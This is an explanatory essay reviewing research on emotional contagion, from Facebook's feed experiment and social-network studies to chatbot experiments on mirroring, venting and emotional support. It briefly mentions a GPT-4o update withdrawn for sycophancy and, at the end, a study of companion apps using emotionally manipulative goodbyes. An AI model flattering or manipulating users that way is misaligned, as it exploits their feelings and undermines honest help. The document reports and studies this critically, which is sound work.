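Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotional states had passed from one person to another, but their experiment never asked anyone how they felt. The linguist Taylor Jones (2014), in *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design*, objected that Facebook could not show it had manipulated emotions. Kramer and colleagues had supported their use of LIWC by citing earlier studies and writing that its scores correlate with self-reports and physiological measures of well-being. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, checked those citations and found little in them to justify the claim. In one of the cited studies, LIWC could not distinguish groups with an upset member from groups without one. Given how poorly word counts did in the studies that compared them with a person's changing feelings, this objection seems to me decisive against the conclusion that emotional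 states were passed on, though it does not undermine the finding that people's word use changed.

Copying would be enough to produce that change. Reading certain words makes related words come to mind more easily, which Jones calls lexical priming. People may also write cheerful posts to conform, because everyone else seems to be writing them. The design is unusually sensitive to both effects because it used the same word lists to choose which posts to hide and to score the outcome. If hiding posts that contain "love" makes users slightly less likely to type "love", that change counts as emotional contagion in the results.

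Kramer and colleagues argued that copying can't be the whole explanation, because people with fewer negative posts in their feeds also wrote more positive words, even though they had no extra positive posts to copy.

Panger argued that hiding positive posts also made the feed more negative in proportion. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, of which 46.8 are positive, 22.4 negative and the rest neutral. If Facebook hides half of the positive posts, 76.6 posts remain, and the negative share rises from 22.4% to 29.2%. The control group's feed stays at 22.4% negative, because random omission leaves the mix unchanged. Hiding negative posts raises the positive share in the same way. On this account, users could have been copying the emotion that had become more common.

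The argument's weak point is posts that contain both positive and negative words. Hiding a post that says "great party, awful hangover" removes some negativity too. If more than about 10.5% of all posts were mixed (46.8% of 22.4%), hiding positive posts would lower the share of negative posts. Mixed posts could easily be that common, since a long post has more chances to include both. Panger acknowledges the problem and reports that Kramer didn't know the figure. Panger assumes the negative share rose because users wrote more negative words, but this takes for granted that people write more of whatever they see more of. I don't think the argument can be settled without knowing how many posts were mixed.

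People may have been reacting to events in their friends' lives rather than to the emotion in the wording. Kramer and colleagues also argued against this explanation, because bad news should then have had a stronger effect than good news, and the two effects were about equal. But the experiment hid only about half as many posts from the group with fewer negative posts as from the group with fewer positive ones. Per hidden post, negative posts had about one and a half times the effect of positive ones, which is roughly what we would expect if people were reacting to news.

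LIWC sorts posts crudely, but its errors probably weakened the effect, and they don't explain why there was one. Jones points out that jazz musicians use "bad" as praise, and LIWC would count their compliments as negative. Errors like this mean that Facebook hid many posts that weren't really positive or negative.

Envy is more of a problem, because a feed full of good news could lead people to write more positive posts while feeling worse. Kramer and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the idea that friends' happy posts make people miserable, but someone who envies a friend's holiday is unlikely to say so on Facebook. Panger describes research by Krasnova and colleagues in which people who felt envy while browsing were more likely to post flattering photos and updates about themselves.

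### Do tiny effects matter?

Pew Research Center described the findings of Kramer and colleagues, the Facebook researchers, as "not much, actually". The researchers had already argued that small effects have large consequences on a network the size of Facebook. They estimated that an effect size of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

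The total is fine as a count of words, but we can learn little about harm from it, because the same total could result from a few people being badly affected or from a great many each typing a slightly different word. Nor can we use it to learn anything useful about any one user.

Their better argument is that the treatment was weak. It hid some of the posts in a feed that already left many out, and moods have plenty of other causes. A small effect here therefore doesn't rule out a larger one from a stronger treatment.

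Noise in the word counts could also make a change in feeling look smaller than it was. If the counts correlate with feelings at 0.2, and the change in words came entirely from a change in feelings, an effect of 0.02 on words would mean an effect of about 0.1 on feelings. If moods have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that is a shift of two points. But if users were copying words, the effect on feelings could be zero or in the opposite direction.

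### Experiments that asked about feelings

Panger's own research gives contagion little support, because people browsing social media didn't feel more of the emotions that were unusually common in posts. He surveyed 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users several times a day for a week, and compared how they felt while browsing with how they felt the rest of the time. They had also rated their own recent posts. Facebook posts were more positive than everyday life, but people browsing Facebook felt slightly more negative than usual, and more envious. Posts on both networks were more energetic than everyday life, while people browsing felt calmer and sleepier. Panger didn't control when people browsed, so they may have picked up their phones when they were already winding down.

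Some researchers have experimented with Facebook use as a whole. Panger describes one study in which people felt worse after 20 minutes on Facebook than after other activities, and a large Danish one in which people assigned to give up Facebook for a week felt better than those who kept using it. Neither study isolates the effect of the emotion in the posts. Participants also knew which group they were in, so they could guess the expected answer.

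In the closest successor to the Facebook experiment, researchers changed the order of posts in people's feeds and asked about their emotions while they scrolled. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), people who saw fewer posts hostile to political opponents rated their anger 4.65 points lower than the control group did (between about 2 and 7 points lower, allowing for the margin of error) and their sadness 3.28 points lower. Excitement and calm didn't change by a statistically significant amount. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running such experiments, describes the reduction in anger and sadness as temporary.

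People themselves reported less anger, which fills the largest gap in the Facebook study. The cause is still unclear. A post that attacks the other party might pass on its author's anger, or it might describe something that would anger the reader regardless of tone.

MIT News reports on studies with more than 1,000 participants that scored the text of the web pages people visited and asked about their mood before and after browsing. *How Online Browsing Shapes* describes an experiment in which people who had to read negative pages reported a lower mood and then chose more negative pages when they could browse freely. The readers' own choices created a feedback loop, without an assistant mirroring their emotions. A chatbot user could create a similar loop by repeatedly asking about whatever is upsetting them.

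Text can also produce a feeling different from the writer's. The review *Emotional Contagion* cites an experiment by Wakefield and Wakefield in which people who read negative product reviews felt more anxious. If an irritated customer's review makes the next buyer anxious, it has affected the buyer's feelings without spreading the irritation.

Studies of "moral contagion" test whether emotional and moral language makes people more likely to share political messages. This differs from emotional contagion, because people can share a message without feeling what its author felt. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) followed up the Facebook study on Twitter, but it observed users without changing what they saw.

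### From a feed to a reply

Social appraisal is probably much stronger with an assistant's reply than with a friend's post, because the reply is about the user, and often about what upset them, while the post is usually about the friend. You can't learn whether your colleague wronged you from a friend's post about being furious with an airline, but an assistant that replies "That is outrageous" is judging what your colleague did. Users also give the reply their full attention, whereas people in the Facebook experiment didn't know that posts were missing from their feeds.

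There is some evidence that it matters whether a message is addressed to the reader. Panger reviews work by Moira Burke, who combined Facebook's activity records with repeated surveys. Written messages from close friends were associated with improvements in well-being. Messages from acquaintances and one-click "likes" were not, and passive browsing was associated with slight declines. These are correlations, and it is hard to say whether a chatbot resembles a close friend, an acquaintance or neither.

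The laboratory chats are a better guide to assistants than the feed is, but they mostly studied how an upset person affects someone else. Hancock and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how a sad person affects a neutral one. With an assistant, the question is how the replies affect a user who is already upset. Hancock's saddened students come closest to that position. Their negative mood fell from 2.74 after the film to 1.60 after the chat, on a scale from 1 to 5, despite the gloomy music and the anagrams. The partner's replies might have caused the fall, or the students might have recovered simply because fifteen minutes had passed. All of them chatted with someone who had watched the small talk, so no group had partners who answered sadness with more sadness.

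## Observing emotion spread through social networks

Researchers who follow moods among real friends over months or years usually have to observe people instead of experimenting on them. They find that friends' moods tend to match, which could have three explanations. One friend may influence the other, people may befriend others who are like them (homophily), or both friends may be reacting to the same event, such as the closure of the factory where they work.

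### Three explanations for the same numbers

Suppose a survey of 100 pairs of friends finds 40 pairs in which both are happy, 40 in which both are unhappy, and 20 mixed pairs. Then 80% of people with a happy friend are happy, compared with 20% of people with an unhappy friend.

Influence could produce these numbers. If people chose friends regardless of mood, there would be about 25 happy pairs, 25 unhappy pairs and 50 mixed ones. In 30 of the mixed pairs, one friend could then adopt the other's mood, making 15 pairs happy and 15 unhappy.

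Friends could have similar moods because of homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, without influencing each other. For example, if half of the people in a network are cheerful by temperament, half are gloomy, and 80 of the 100 friendships are between people of the same type, friends will usually have similar moods even if nobody's mood ever changes.

Shared events could also make friends' moods match. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of friends, people choose friends regardless of mood, but 60 pairs go through an event together that leaves both friends happy in 30 pairs and both unhappy in the other 30. The remaining 40 pairs split by chance into 10 happy, 10 unhappy and 20 mixed.

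The correlation is identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention. Cheering up one friend in each pair would improve the other's mood only if friends influence each other.

### Happiness in Framingham

The best-known attempt to separate these explanations uses the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed the health of people from a Massachusetts town since 1948. Its staff regularly asked participants to name a close friend who would know where to find them, and many of those friends were participants too. In *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*, Fowler and Christakis (2008) used these records to study 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003. To count as happy, a person had to give the highest possible answers to four questions about the past week, such as how often they had enjoyed life, and about 60% did.

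Happy people clustered in the network. A person was 15.3% more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy, 9.8% more likely if the happy person was two steps away, and 5.6% more likely at three steps. These figures measure the clustering but don't identify its cause.

Fowler and Christakis tested for influence by checking whether people became happier when someone close to them did, controlling for how happy both had been at the previous examination. When a friend living within a mile became happy, a person's chance of being happy rose by 25%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of plausible values, ran from 1% to 57%. The increase was 34% for next-door neighbours (7% to 70%) and 8% for spouses who lived together (0.2% to 16%). Coworkers and friends who lived farther away had no significant effect.

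Fowler and Christakis also argued against shared events as the explanation. Suppose Ann names Bea as her friend, but Bea names someone else. Ann probably cares more about Bea than Bea does about Ann, so influence should run mainly from Bea to Ann, whereas a shared event such as a factory closure would affect both. Among nearby friends, the apparent effect was 63% when each had named the other, 25% when only the person being influenced had named the friend, and 12% (not significant) when only the friend had named that person.

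Influence would produce this order, but the last two intervals, 1% to 57% and −13% to 47%, largely overlap. *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) strengthens the argument somewhat because it found the same pattern for body weight among American adolescents. Adolescents seemed to be influenced by the friends they named but not by the people who named them.

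The role of distance is harder to interpret. In Fowler and Christakis's earlier work on obesity, friends hundreds of miles away seemed to matter as much as friends next door, which they took as evidence against shared surroundings. For happiness, only people nearby mattered. They suggested that emotions need physical proximity to spread, but shared surroundings would produce the same pattern. They point out that neighbours elsewhere on the block had no significant effect, but a very local shared cause, such as a noisy building site next door, could still explain the pattern.

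The study also covers a much longer timescale than a chat. It compares people's happiness at intervals of several years, with typical examination dates of 1986, 1996 and 2000.

### Contagious acne

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the standard methods for detecting social network effects to traits that teenagers presumably don't catch from their friends. In data on 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents, having a friend with acne went with 62% higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches went with 47% higher odds of headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height went with almost a fifth of an inch of the person's own. All three effects shrank and lost statistical significance once Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the friends' shared environment. Hainmueller (2009), in *Is Height Contagious?*,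 compares this to a placebo test. If a method detects contagion where there is none, shared environment may also explain the contagion it detects elsewhere.

In *Social Contagion Theory*, Christakis and Fowler correctly reply that the acne and headache results were not statistically significant even before the adjustment. They add that teenagers could influence what their friends report as acne or a headache, and could affect their friends' height through shared smoking, diet or exercise.

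The first point is fair, but it doesn't help the happiness study much. The interval for nearby friends starts at 1%, so that result only just passes the test that the acne result fails. The height result passed easily, and shared smoking seems a strained explanation for it.

The intervals may also be too narrow, because standard statistical methods treat people as independent and people in a social network aren't. *Social network dependence and the replication crisis* (Ogburn, 2022) reports striking evidence of such dependence in papers based on the Framingham data, and warns that ignoring it can make associations appear where none exist.

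### Why statistical controls don't settle it

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) argues more generally that similarity between friends can look like contagion. Suppose people tend to befriend others who are as optimistic as they are, and nobody has measured optimism. If Bea is happy in 1996, she is probably an optimist. Her friend Ann is then probably an optimist too, and likely to be happy in 2000. Bea's earlier mood predicts Ann's later mood although neither has affected the other. Controlling for Ann's mood in 1996 doesn't solve this, because one week's mood is only a rough guide to how optimistic she is. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Researchers have to measure the traits that matter or make strong assumptions about them.

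Shalizi and Thomas also showed that who names whom as a friend can be misleading evidence of influence. They simulated 400 people who tended to befriend others with similar levels of a hidden trait. Each person named one friend, with some preference for people near the middle of the trait's range. An outcome then rose faster in people with more of the trait, and nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to influence the namer more than the namer influenced the friend, compared with about 50% for an unbiased test.

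Friendships that end can also bias the results, because Christakis and Fowler's models include only pairs who stayed friends from one examination to the next. If people stop being friends when they become less alike, the remaining pairs will have changed in similar ways even if neither friend influenced the other. *The “unfriending” problem* (Noel and Nyhan, 2011) uses simulations to show that this inflates estimates of influence. Christakis and Fowler answer that friendships in Framingham were too stable for the bias to be large.

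Christakis and Fowler also think the conditions Shalizi and Thomas describe are unlikely in real networks. They cite a simulation by Iwashyna and colleagues in which the pair's method reliably detected influence, even though people chose friends by a hidden trait. This is compatible with Shalizi and Thomas's simulation, which shows only that the method can fail, not that it always does. We can't tell which simulation is closer to the Framingham network, because that depends on traits nobody measured.

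VanderWeele calculated how strong hidden factors would have to be to explain away Christakis and Fowler's results. In defending their work, Christakis and Fowler quote his conclusion that the findings on obesity and smoking are "reasonably robust" and those on happiness and loneliness "somewhat less so".

None of this shows that happiness doesn't spread. Similarly, in *Here’s a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman took back calling the claim that obesity spreads "debunked", but still held that the original data didn't support it. Christakis had pointed him to many later experiments on social contagion, including one with 24,702 villagers in Honduras, though that one was about health behaviours, not moods.

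### Using rain instead of an experiment

An outside event can sometimes partly replace an experiment if it serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain this way. If rain in Seattle makes people there post more gloomily, and their friends in dry Phoenix then do the same, the friends' similar temperaments can't be the reason, because temperament doesn't depend on whether it rained in Seattle that day.

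The data covered 1,180 days of posts by English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities. For each city and day, Coviello and colleagues used LIWC to calculate the shares of posts with positive and negative words. They first estimated that rain reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16% in the city where it fell. They then estimated how posts by people in dry cities changed with the rain-predicted changes in their friends' posts. As a simplified example, if rain adds 100 negative posts in one city and friends elsewhere write 50 more as a result, each added post has led to half a post on average.

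The actual estimates were much higher. Each additional negative post led friends to write 1.29 more negative posts, and each additional positive post led them to write 1.75 more positive ones. Coviello and colleagues summarise this as one to two other people affected for every person the rain affected directly.

These totals cover all of a person's friends. For someone with 200 friends, 1.29 extra posts is about one extra post per 155 friends. The result is therefore compatible with the tiny effects in Facebook's feed experiment, and it doesn't suggest that one gloomy message has much effect on one reader.

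The method works only if rain changes what people post, which it did, and is unrelated to other causes of their friends' mood. To make the second condition more plausible, Coviello and colleagues looked only at friends in cities where it wasn't raining. They also adjusted for lasting differences between cities and for events, such as holidays, that affect everyone on the same day.

The third assumption, that rain affects distant friends only through posts, is the hardest to check. Rain in Chicago can also cancel a flight to Dallas or postpone a baseball game that a friend there wanted to watch, and friends can complain to each other by phone. Coviello and colleagues found that future rain had no effect on today's posts, and that adjusting for posts about the weather barely changed the estimates. These checks are useful, but they don't rule out effects through other routes, such as cancelled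 flights.

Rain also changes positive and negative posts at the same time, so we can't use it to tell which change affected friends. This casts doubt on the finding that positive posts are more contagious than negative ones.

Estimates above one are odd in any case. If each of the 1.75 extra posts had the same effect on its own readers, the next round would bring about 3.1 posts and the one after that 5.4, growing without limit like a multiplier above 1 in the simple loop. Emotional posts on Facebook don't grow this way, so either the effect weakens as it spreads or the estimate includes something other than influence. Because the study measured emotion with LIWC, which counts words, the friends in dry cities may also have changed their wording more than their feelings.

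### What Twitter users had just seen

Ferrara and Yang looked at what people could have read shortly before they posted. They took 3,800 random Twitter users and one week of tweets from September 2014. For each tweet, they collected all posts from the previous hour by accounts the user followed, and kept the tweet only if there were at least 20 such posts. They sorted the tweets into negative, neutral and positive with SentiStrength, a program that uses word lists and rules for things like negation.

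For comparison, the researchers built a null model, a version of the data in which exposure has no connection with what a user posts. They pooled every tweet that any user could have seen, then paired each tweet a user posted with a random selection from that pool.

| Tweets from the previous hour | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | 17.29% | 48.27% | 34.44% |
| Before a negative tweet | 21.63% | 45.02% | 33.35% |
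| Before a positive tweet | 16.00% | 45.05% | 38.94% |

Compared with the null model, users had been exposed to 4.34 percentage points more negative content before posting something negative, and 4.50 points more positive content before posting something positive.

Pooling everyone's exposure is a serious weakness because differences between users remain in the results. Suppose one user follows gloomy accounts, whose tweets are 30% negative, and 30% of that user's own tweets are negative too. For another user, who tweets equally often, both figures are 10%. Their pooled exposure is 20% negative. But the gloomy user writes three-quarters of the negative tweets, so the average exposure before a negative tweet is 25%, five points higher. This gap is slightly larger than the one observed in the real data, even though neither user was influenced by anything they saw.

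Comparing each user only with themselves would remove these lasting differences but not the effects of shared events. When a football team loses, a fan and the accounts they follow may all complain within the hour. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that their design can't separate contagion from homophily, and that they assumed users read everything in their feeds.

They also report an almost perfect straight-line relationship (R² = 0.975) between the emotion users were exposed to and the emotion they expressed. But they calculated R² from averages over large groups of tweets, which hides most of the variation between individual tweets, so the high value doesn't mean that a user's feed almost completely determines what they write.

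### The same problem in chat logs

Some of these difficulties disappear with an assistant. Users and assistants have no friends in common, and the factory closure that upset the user didn't separately affect the assistant. But the user's mood still affects when they open a chat, what they write and how the assistant answers.

Suppose an assistant exactly mirrors the anger of two users, one at 80 and the other at 40. If its replies have no effect on either user (*b* = 0) and 80% of a feeling remains after each turn, the users will be at 64 and 32 after one turn. The user who received the angrier reply is twice as angry as the other, but the reply didn't cause the difference. The timing of chats can mislead in the opposite direction, making the assistant seem calming, because people who start a chat at their angriest will usually calm down anyway.

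Chat logs do have one advantage over friendship networks. A friend can react to things that no researcher records, such as tone of voice, but a text assistant's reply depends only on the text the model receives, including any instructions and stored memories, and on some randomness in how it chooses words. A researcher with all of that text would have everything through which the user's mood could have shaped the reply. Collecting it is close to one of the solutions Shalizi and Thomas describe, in which the researcher measures whatever connects the hidden trait to the friendship.

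In practice, no two users write the same conversation, so researchers have to compare similar ones, such as those whose messages have the same anger score. If the score misses a user's sarcasm and the assistant responds to that sarcasm, the user's mood is a hidden cause again.

Much as people unfriend each other on a social network, a furious user who finds a soothing reply patronising may close the chat, and the log then contains no further messages from them. The users who stay will be calmer on average, so soothing replies could appear to calm people partly because the replies drove the angriest users away.

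A model update that takes effect on a particular day could serve the same purpose as rain, because it changes the replies without directly changing the users. But an update rarely changes only the emotion in the replies. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew also made the model more sycophantic, so if users had become angrier that week, the emotion in its replies might not have been the cause.

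## Chatbot experiments within a single conversation

Randomised experiments assign chatbot replies by chance, so they avoid the main problem with chat logs, where the user's mood influences the replies. Most of the experiments below involve chats of four to ten minutes. Their weakness is usually the outcome measure, because many researchers asked users what they thought of the chatbot rather than how they felt.

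### Cheerful, rude and anxious chatbots

Customers give cheerful human staff better ratings. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Bots with Feelings* (2022), Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested whether the same is true of chatbots. In the first, 155 students asked for help with an item missing from an order. They knew whether they were writing to a person or a chatbot, and the replies were either plain ("I am handling your request today") or cheerful ("I am delighted to handle your request today!"). Cheerfulness raised average satisfaction with the human agent from 5.86 to 6.57 out of 7 (Mitchell, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023), but made no significant difference to satisfaction with the chatbot.

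In the second experiment, 88 participants imagined returning a textbook with help from a cheerful or a neutral chatbot. Han, Yin and Zhang separated participants who expected a service agent to be sociable from those who only wanted the job done.

| Participants | Satisfaction with neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with cheerful chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expect sociability | 5.46 | 6.35 |
| Want the job done | 6.71 | 6.28 |

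The first experiment's null result could therefore come from two opposite reactions that cancel out. But each cell of this table contains only about 22 people. Participants also didn't answer the questions about their expectations until after the chat, according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), so a cheerful chatbot might have made some of them feel more sociable.

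The third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, was designed to find the reason. According to Elizabeth Han in Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, customers did catch positive emotion from the chatbot, much as they would from a person. But the cheerfulness also clashed with their belief that machines can't feel, which lowered their opinion of the service, and the two effects cancelled out. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would therefore miss the change in users' mood.

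Rudeness seems to affect people's emotions whether they think it comes from a person or a chatbot. In a bachelor's thesis, *Does it matter who is rude?*, Ludlage (2026) had 104 people chat for four minutes with an OpenAI model that was either polite or rude. Half of them believed they were chatting with another participant. On the PANAS afterwards, people reported more positive affect if the model had been polite and more negative affect, including irritation and anger, if it had been rude. Who they thought they were chatting with had no significant effect, although groups of about 26 are too small to rule out a moderate one.

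This is probably a reaction to what the chatbots said rather than contagion. The polite chatbot kept to hobbies and routines, while the rude one challenged what people told it and dismissed some of their remarks. Most people find that annoying even if they don't catch any annoyance from the chatbot. The scripted teammates in Cheshin's negotiation game present the same difficulty, because their angry messages were aimed at the person reading them.

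*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots that discussed donating to charity. People who talked with pessimistic versions ended up in a lower emotional state than those who talked with optimistic ones, and trusted the chatbot less, yet tended to donate more. Content and tone also changed together in this experiment, because a pessimistic account of a charity's cause contains bleaker claims as well as a bleaker tone, and either could have lowered people's mood.

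In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues came closer to isolating displayed emotion. They prompted GPT-4 to write like an anxious person in one chat and a calm person in another, in random order. They analysed the messages of 89 people who knew they were chatting with software, using a second copy of GPT-4 to classify every message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Participants wrote more negative messages to the anxious version (d = 0.50) and fewer positive ones (d = 0.29).

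These effects are much larger than the 0.02 in Facebook's feed experiment, as we might expect when the emotional text is a direct reply. But they are still effects on the emotion users express, which may differ from what they feel. If a chatbot writes that it is terribly nervous about tomorrow and the user answers "Oh no, that sounds awful", a classifier may well count the answer as negative, though the user is only being kind.

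Users' messages did not always follow the chatbot's tone. In a second experiment, Castiello and colleagues had 97 people chat with an extroverted and an introverted version. The extroverted version wrote far more positive messages (d = 1.61), yet the sentiment of the users' messages did not differ significantly between the two. In the simple loop, *b* is how strongly a reply's emotion affects the user. It may be close to zero for enthusiasm and larger for displayed distress. Or people may find more to say to someone who is worried.

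In the anxiety experiment, the higher participants scored on an anxiety questionnaire, the more their share of negative messages rose with the anxious version compared with the calm one (a standardised coefficient of 0.28). This fits the expectation that, if anxious replies amplify anxiety, they should affect anxious people most. However, participants filled in the questionnaire only after both chats, and it covers symptoms in general, so it doesn't show how anxious anyone felt when a chat began. Anxious people also have more worries of their own to mention once a chatbot has brought up the subject, which could explain the result.

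### Support from software and from strangers

Experiments on emotional support start with users who have something to be upset or excited about, so they are closer to the case of the furious employee. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 people. Everyone recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, and the first study ended after this choice.

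The other two studies randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text chat with either another participant or a model (GPT-4o in one study, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). The human listener and the model received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, 529 people had talked with an AI and 415 with a human.

Participants rated the AI significantly higher than the human on empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for an AI. Among them, the AI scored 0.72 points higher on empathy, 1.09 on enjoyment and 1.22 on satisfaction. People who had wanted a human but got the AI did not rate its empathy or their enjoyment significantly higher than either group that talked to a human did, though they were somewhat more satisfied.

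Shi and colleagues found that the AI's replies seemed more empathetic to people who had chosen their source. The wording doesn't explain this, because when a language model scored the empathy in the replies, the scores were practically identical whether or not the user had wanted an AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) also give expectations a central role. In six studies of AI support after minor unpleasantness such as rudeness, with 3,341 people in total, they found that people's beliefs about whether an AI can experience anything shape how they take its support.

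The five-minute chats also affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Of those who had chatted with an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a human. The published outcomes of these two studies are preferences and ratings of the partner and the conversation, not measures of the participant's mood. Someone can find a conversation empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying and still be just as angry afterward, and they might even enjoy it because it gave them good reasons to be angry.

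### Venting to an AI

In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people describe a frustrating experience with another person, once to a chatbot and once in a journal, a week apart and in varying order. According to a summary by Singapore Management University, the chatbot was My AI, Snapchat's assistant, the chat lasted ten minutes, and the journal was a Word document. Participants rated their emotions after each session, and reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chatbot than after the journal. Sadness, stress and the feeling of being supported did not differ significantly.

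Putting feelings into words can't fully explain the difference, since participants did that in both sessions. The chatbot might have reduced their anger through sympathy, advice, questions that led them away from the grievance, or the pauses while they waited for and read a reply. The journal might also have prolonged their anger, since spending ten minutes alone typing out everything a flatmate did wrong may keep someone angry. Without a third session in which people neither wrote nor chatted, we can't tell whether the chatbot reduced the anger or the journal prolonged it.

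Sadness did not differ, which fits the distinction between high and low arousal but may only reflect the task. A frustrating encounter leaves most people angry rather than sad, so there was probably less sadness to relieve.

A follow-up, *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it matters if people believe their listener is human. The 279 participants vented either to a labelled AI or to what they took to be a human. An AI wrote the replies in both cases, with slight edits in the second to make them pass as a person's. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose about as much in one group as in the other, so believing the listener is human apparently adds little. But the experiment had no group that didn't vent, so the improvement could be the ordinary fading of a bad mood that participants had just stirred up by recalling the incident.

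To test whether the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies matters, researchers have to use the same chatbot and vary only the tone. *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) reports the best experiment of this kind, which is also the closest to a randomised test of mirroring.

### Replies that share the user's anger

Li and Shih analysed data from 1,208 American employees. Each wrote at least 80 words about a recent event at work that had made them angry, then rated their current anger about it and their positive and negative affect. They then exchanged five rounds of messages with an AI, which some of them believed was a human expert.

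In every condition the AI offered cognitive reappraisal, which means helping someone see an event differently so that it provokes less emotion. For example, it might suggest to the employee whose analysis was stolen that the manager didn't know who did the work when giving thanks. In half of the conditions the AI also validated the user's emotion by naming it, affirming that it was legitimate, and then mirroring it, which means expressing a simulated version of the same feeling.

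Participants judged reappraisal more effective when the chatbot validated their emotions too. Those who received validation were also less angry than those whose chatbot did not acknowledge their emotions, according to UCLA Anderson Review, the magazine of the business school where both researchers work. All participants had written out their grievance before the first rating, so putting feelings into words can't account for the difference, and the tone and content of the replies must have contributed to it.

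Mirroring was accompanied by less anger in this experiment, whereas in the simple loop it can only keep a feeling going. Perhaps people are more willing to consider another view of a situation when the person suggesting it has first agreed that they have a right to be angry. Li and Shih's analysis gives this explanation some support, since validation raised ratings of the partner's empathy, support and expertise, and higher ratings predicted better outcomes. That analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, though, because people who already feel better may rate the partner higher on everything.

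The result also has a narrow scope. The validating AI said that the anger made sense and then tried to reduce it. The experiment didn't test a chatbot that only shared the user's outrage, or one that agreed the colleague is a thief. Both arms included reappraisal, so the experiment can't show what validation does alone. Li and Shih cite an experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti in which people who received validating responses during a stressful task had less negative affect and a lower heart rate than people who received invalidating ones. But the same difference would appear if validation had no effect and invalidation upset people.

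The contrast between the two versions also wasn't very sharp. When asked afterwards what their partner had done, only 61.7% of people in the validating conditions chose "Validating and mirroring my emotions" over "Being neutral". In the neutral conditions, 73.6% correctly chose neutral.

Participants rated reappraisal as less effective when they thought it came from an AI. This seems to conflict with the second venting study, in which a labelled AI and a supposed human brought similar relief, but that study asked people about their own stress, not how effective the helper was. The comparison between labels is also less reliable than the one between tones, because Li and Shih removed 87 people who didn't believe that their "human" partner was human, and there was no corresponding group of sceptics to remove from the AI conditions.

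Castiello and colleagues randomised another kind of mirroring, that of personality. In their third experiment, 100 people completed a personality questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one prompted to share their personality and the other to have the opposite one. Participants felt closer to the version like themselves (d = 0.57) and sent it fewer mixed and negative messages.

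The chatbot mirrored participants' personalities rather than their passing emotions, and the two versions differed in more than similarity. The mirroring version wrote many more positive messages (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74). People tend to describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the opposite personality is often disagreeable. Participants may have preferred the mirroring version partly because it was nicer. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, a 2025 study of a talking robot called NAO, studies something closer to emotional mirroring, but the outcomes named in its title are people's beliefs about the robot's mind and their empathy for it.

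### Which of these could detect amplification?

When everyone starts out angry, we can compare average anger at the end to see which reply left more anger behind. In that sense, validation damped anger in Li and Shih's participants, compared with plain reappraisal. But we can't tell from the average whether the replies acted on the anger or lifted everyone's mood regardless of how angry they were.

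Researchers also need a rating from before the chat to tell the two apart, because the difference is how strongly the feeling after the chat depends on the feeling before it.

Li and Shih collected that rating from roughly 300 people in each of four conditions and have made their data public, so anyone could check whether final anger depends less on starting anger when the replies are validating. This would be a more direct test than most, though the range of feelings is limited because every participant had just recalled something infuriating, and noise in a single rating would shrink the difference.

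The other experiments each lack a measurement needed to test for amplification. Ludlage measured affect only after the chat, which allows a fair comparison of averages but doesn't show how each person's emotions changed. The first venting study also took its ratings only after each session. Shi and colleagues included people with good news as well as people with bad news, and asked them before the chat about the emotions in the experience they had recalled. If the researchers had also asked how participants felt at the end, they could have compared a supportive AI's effect on excitement with its effect on distress. In Liao's experiment on a student-advising chatbot, participants recalled a positive, neutral or negative experience and then chatted with an empathetic or an unempathetic version. That design is nearly ideal, but the experiment measured how participants perceived the chatbot rather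 than how they felt.

### Goodbyes that make people angry

A chatbot can also provoke a feeling that the user did not have when the conversation began. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on one wellness app, in 23.2% on the older chatbot Cleverbot, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

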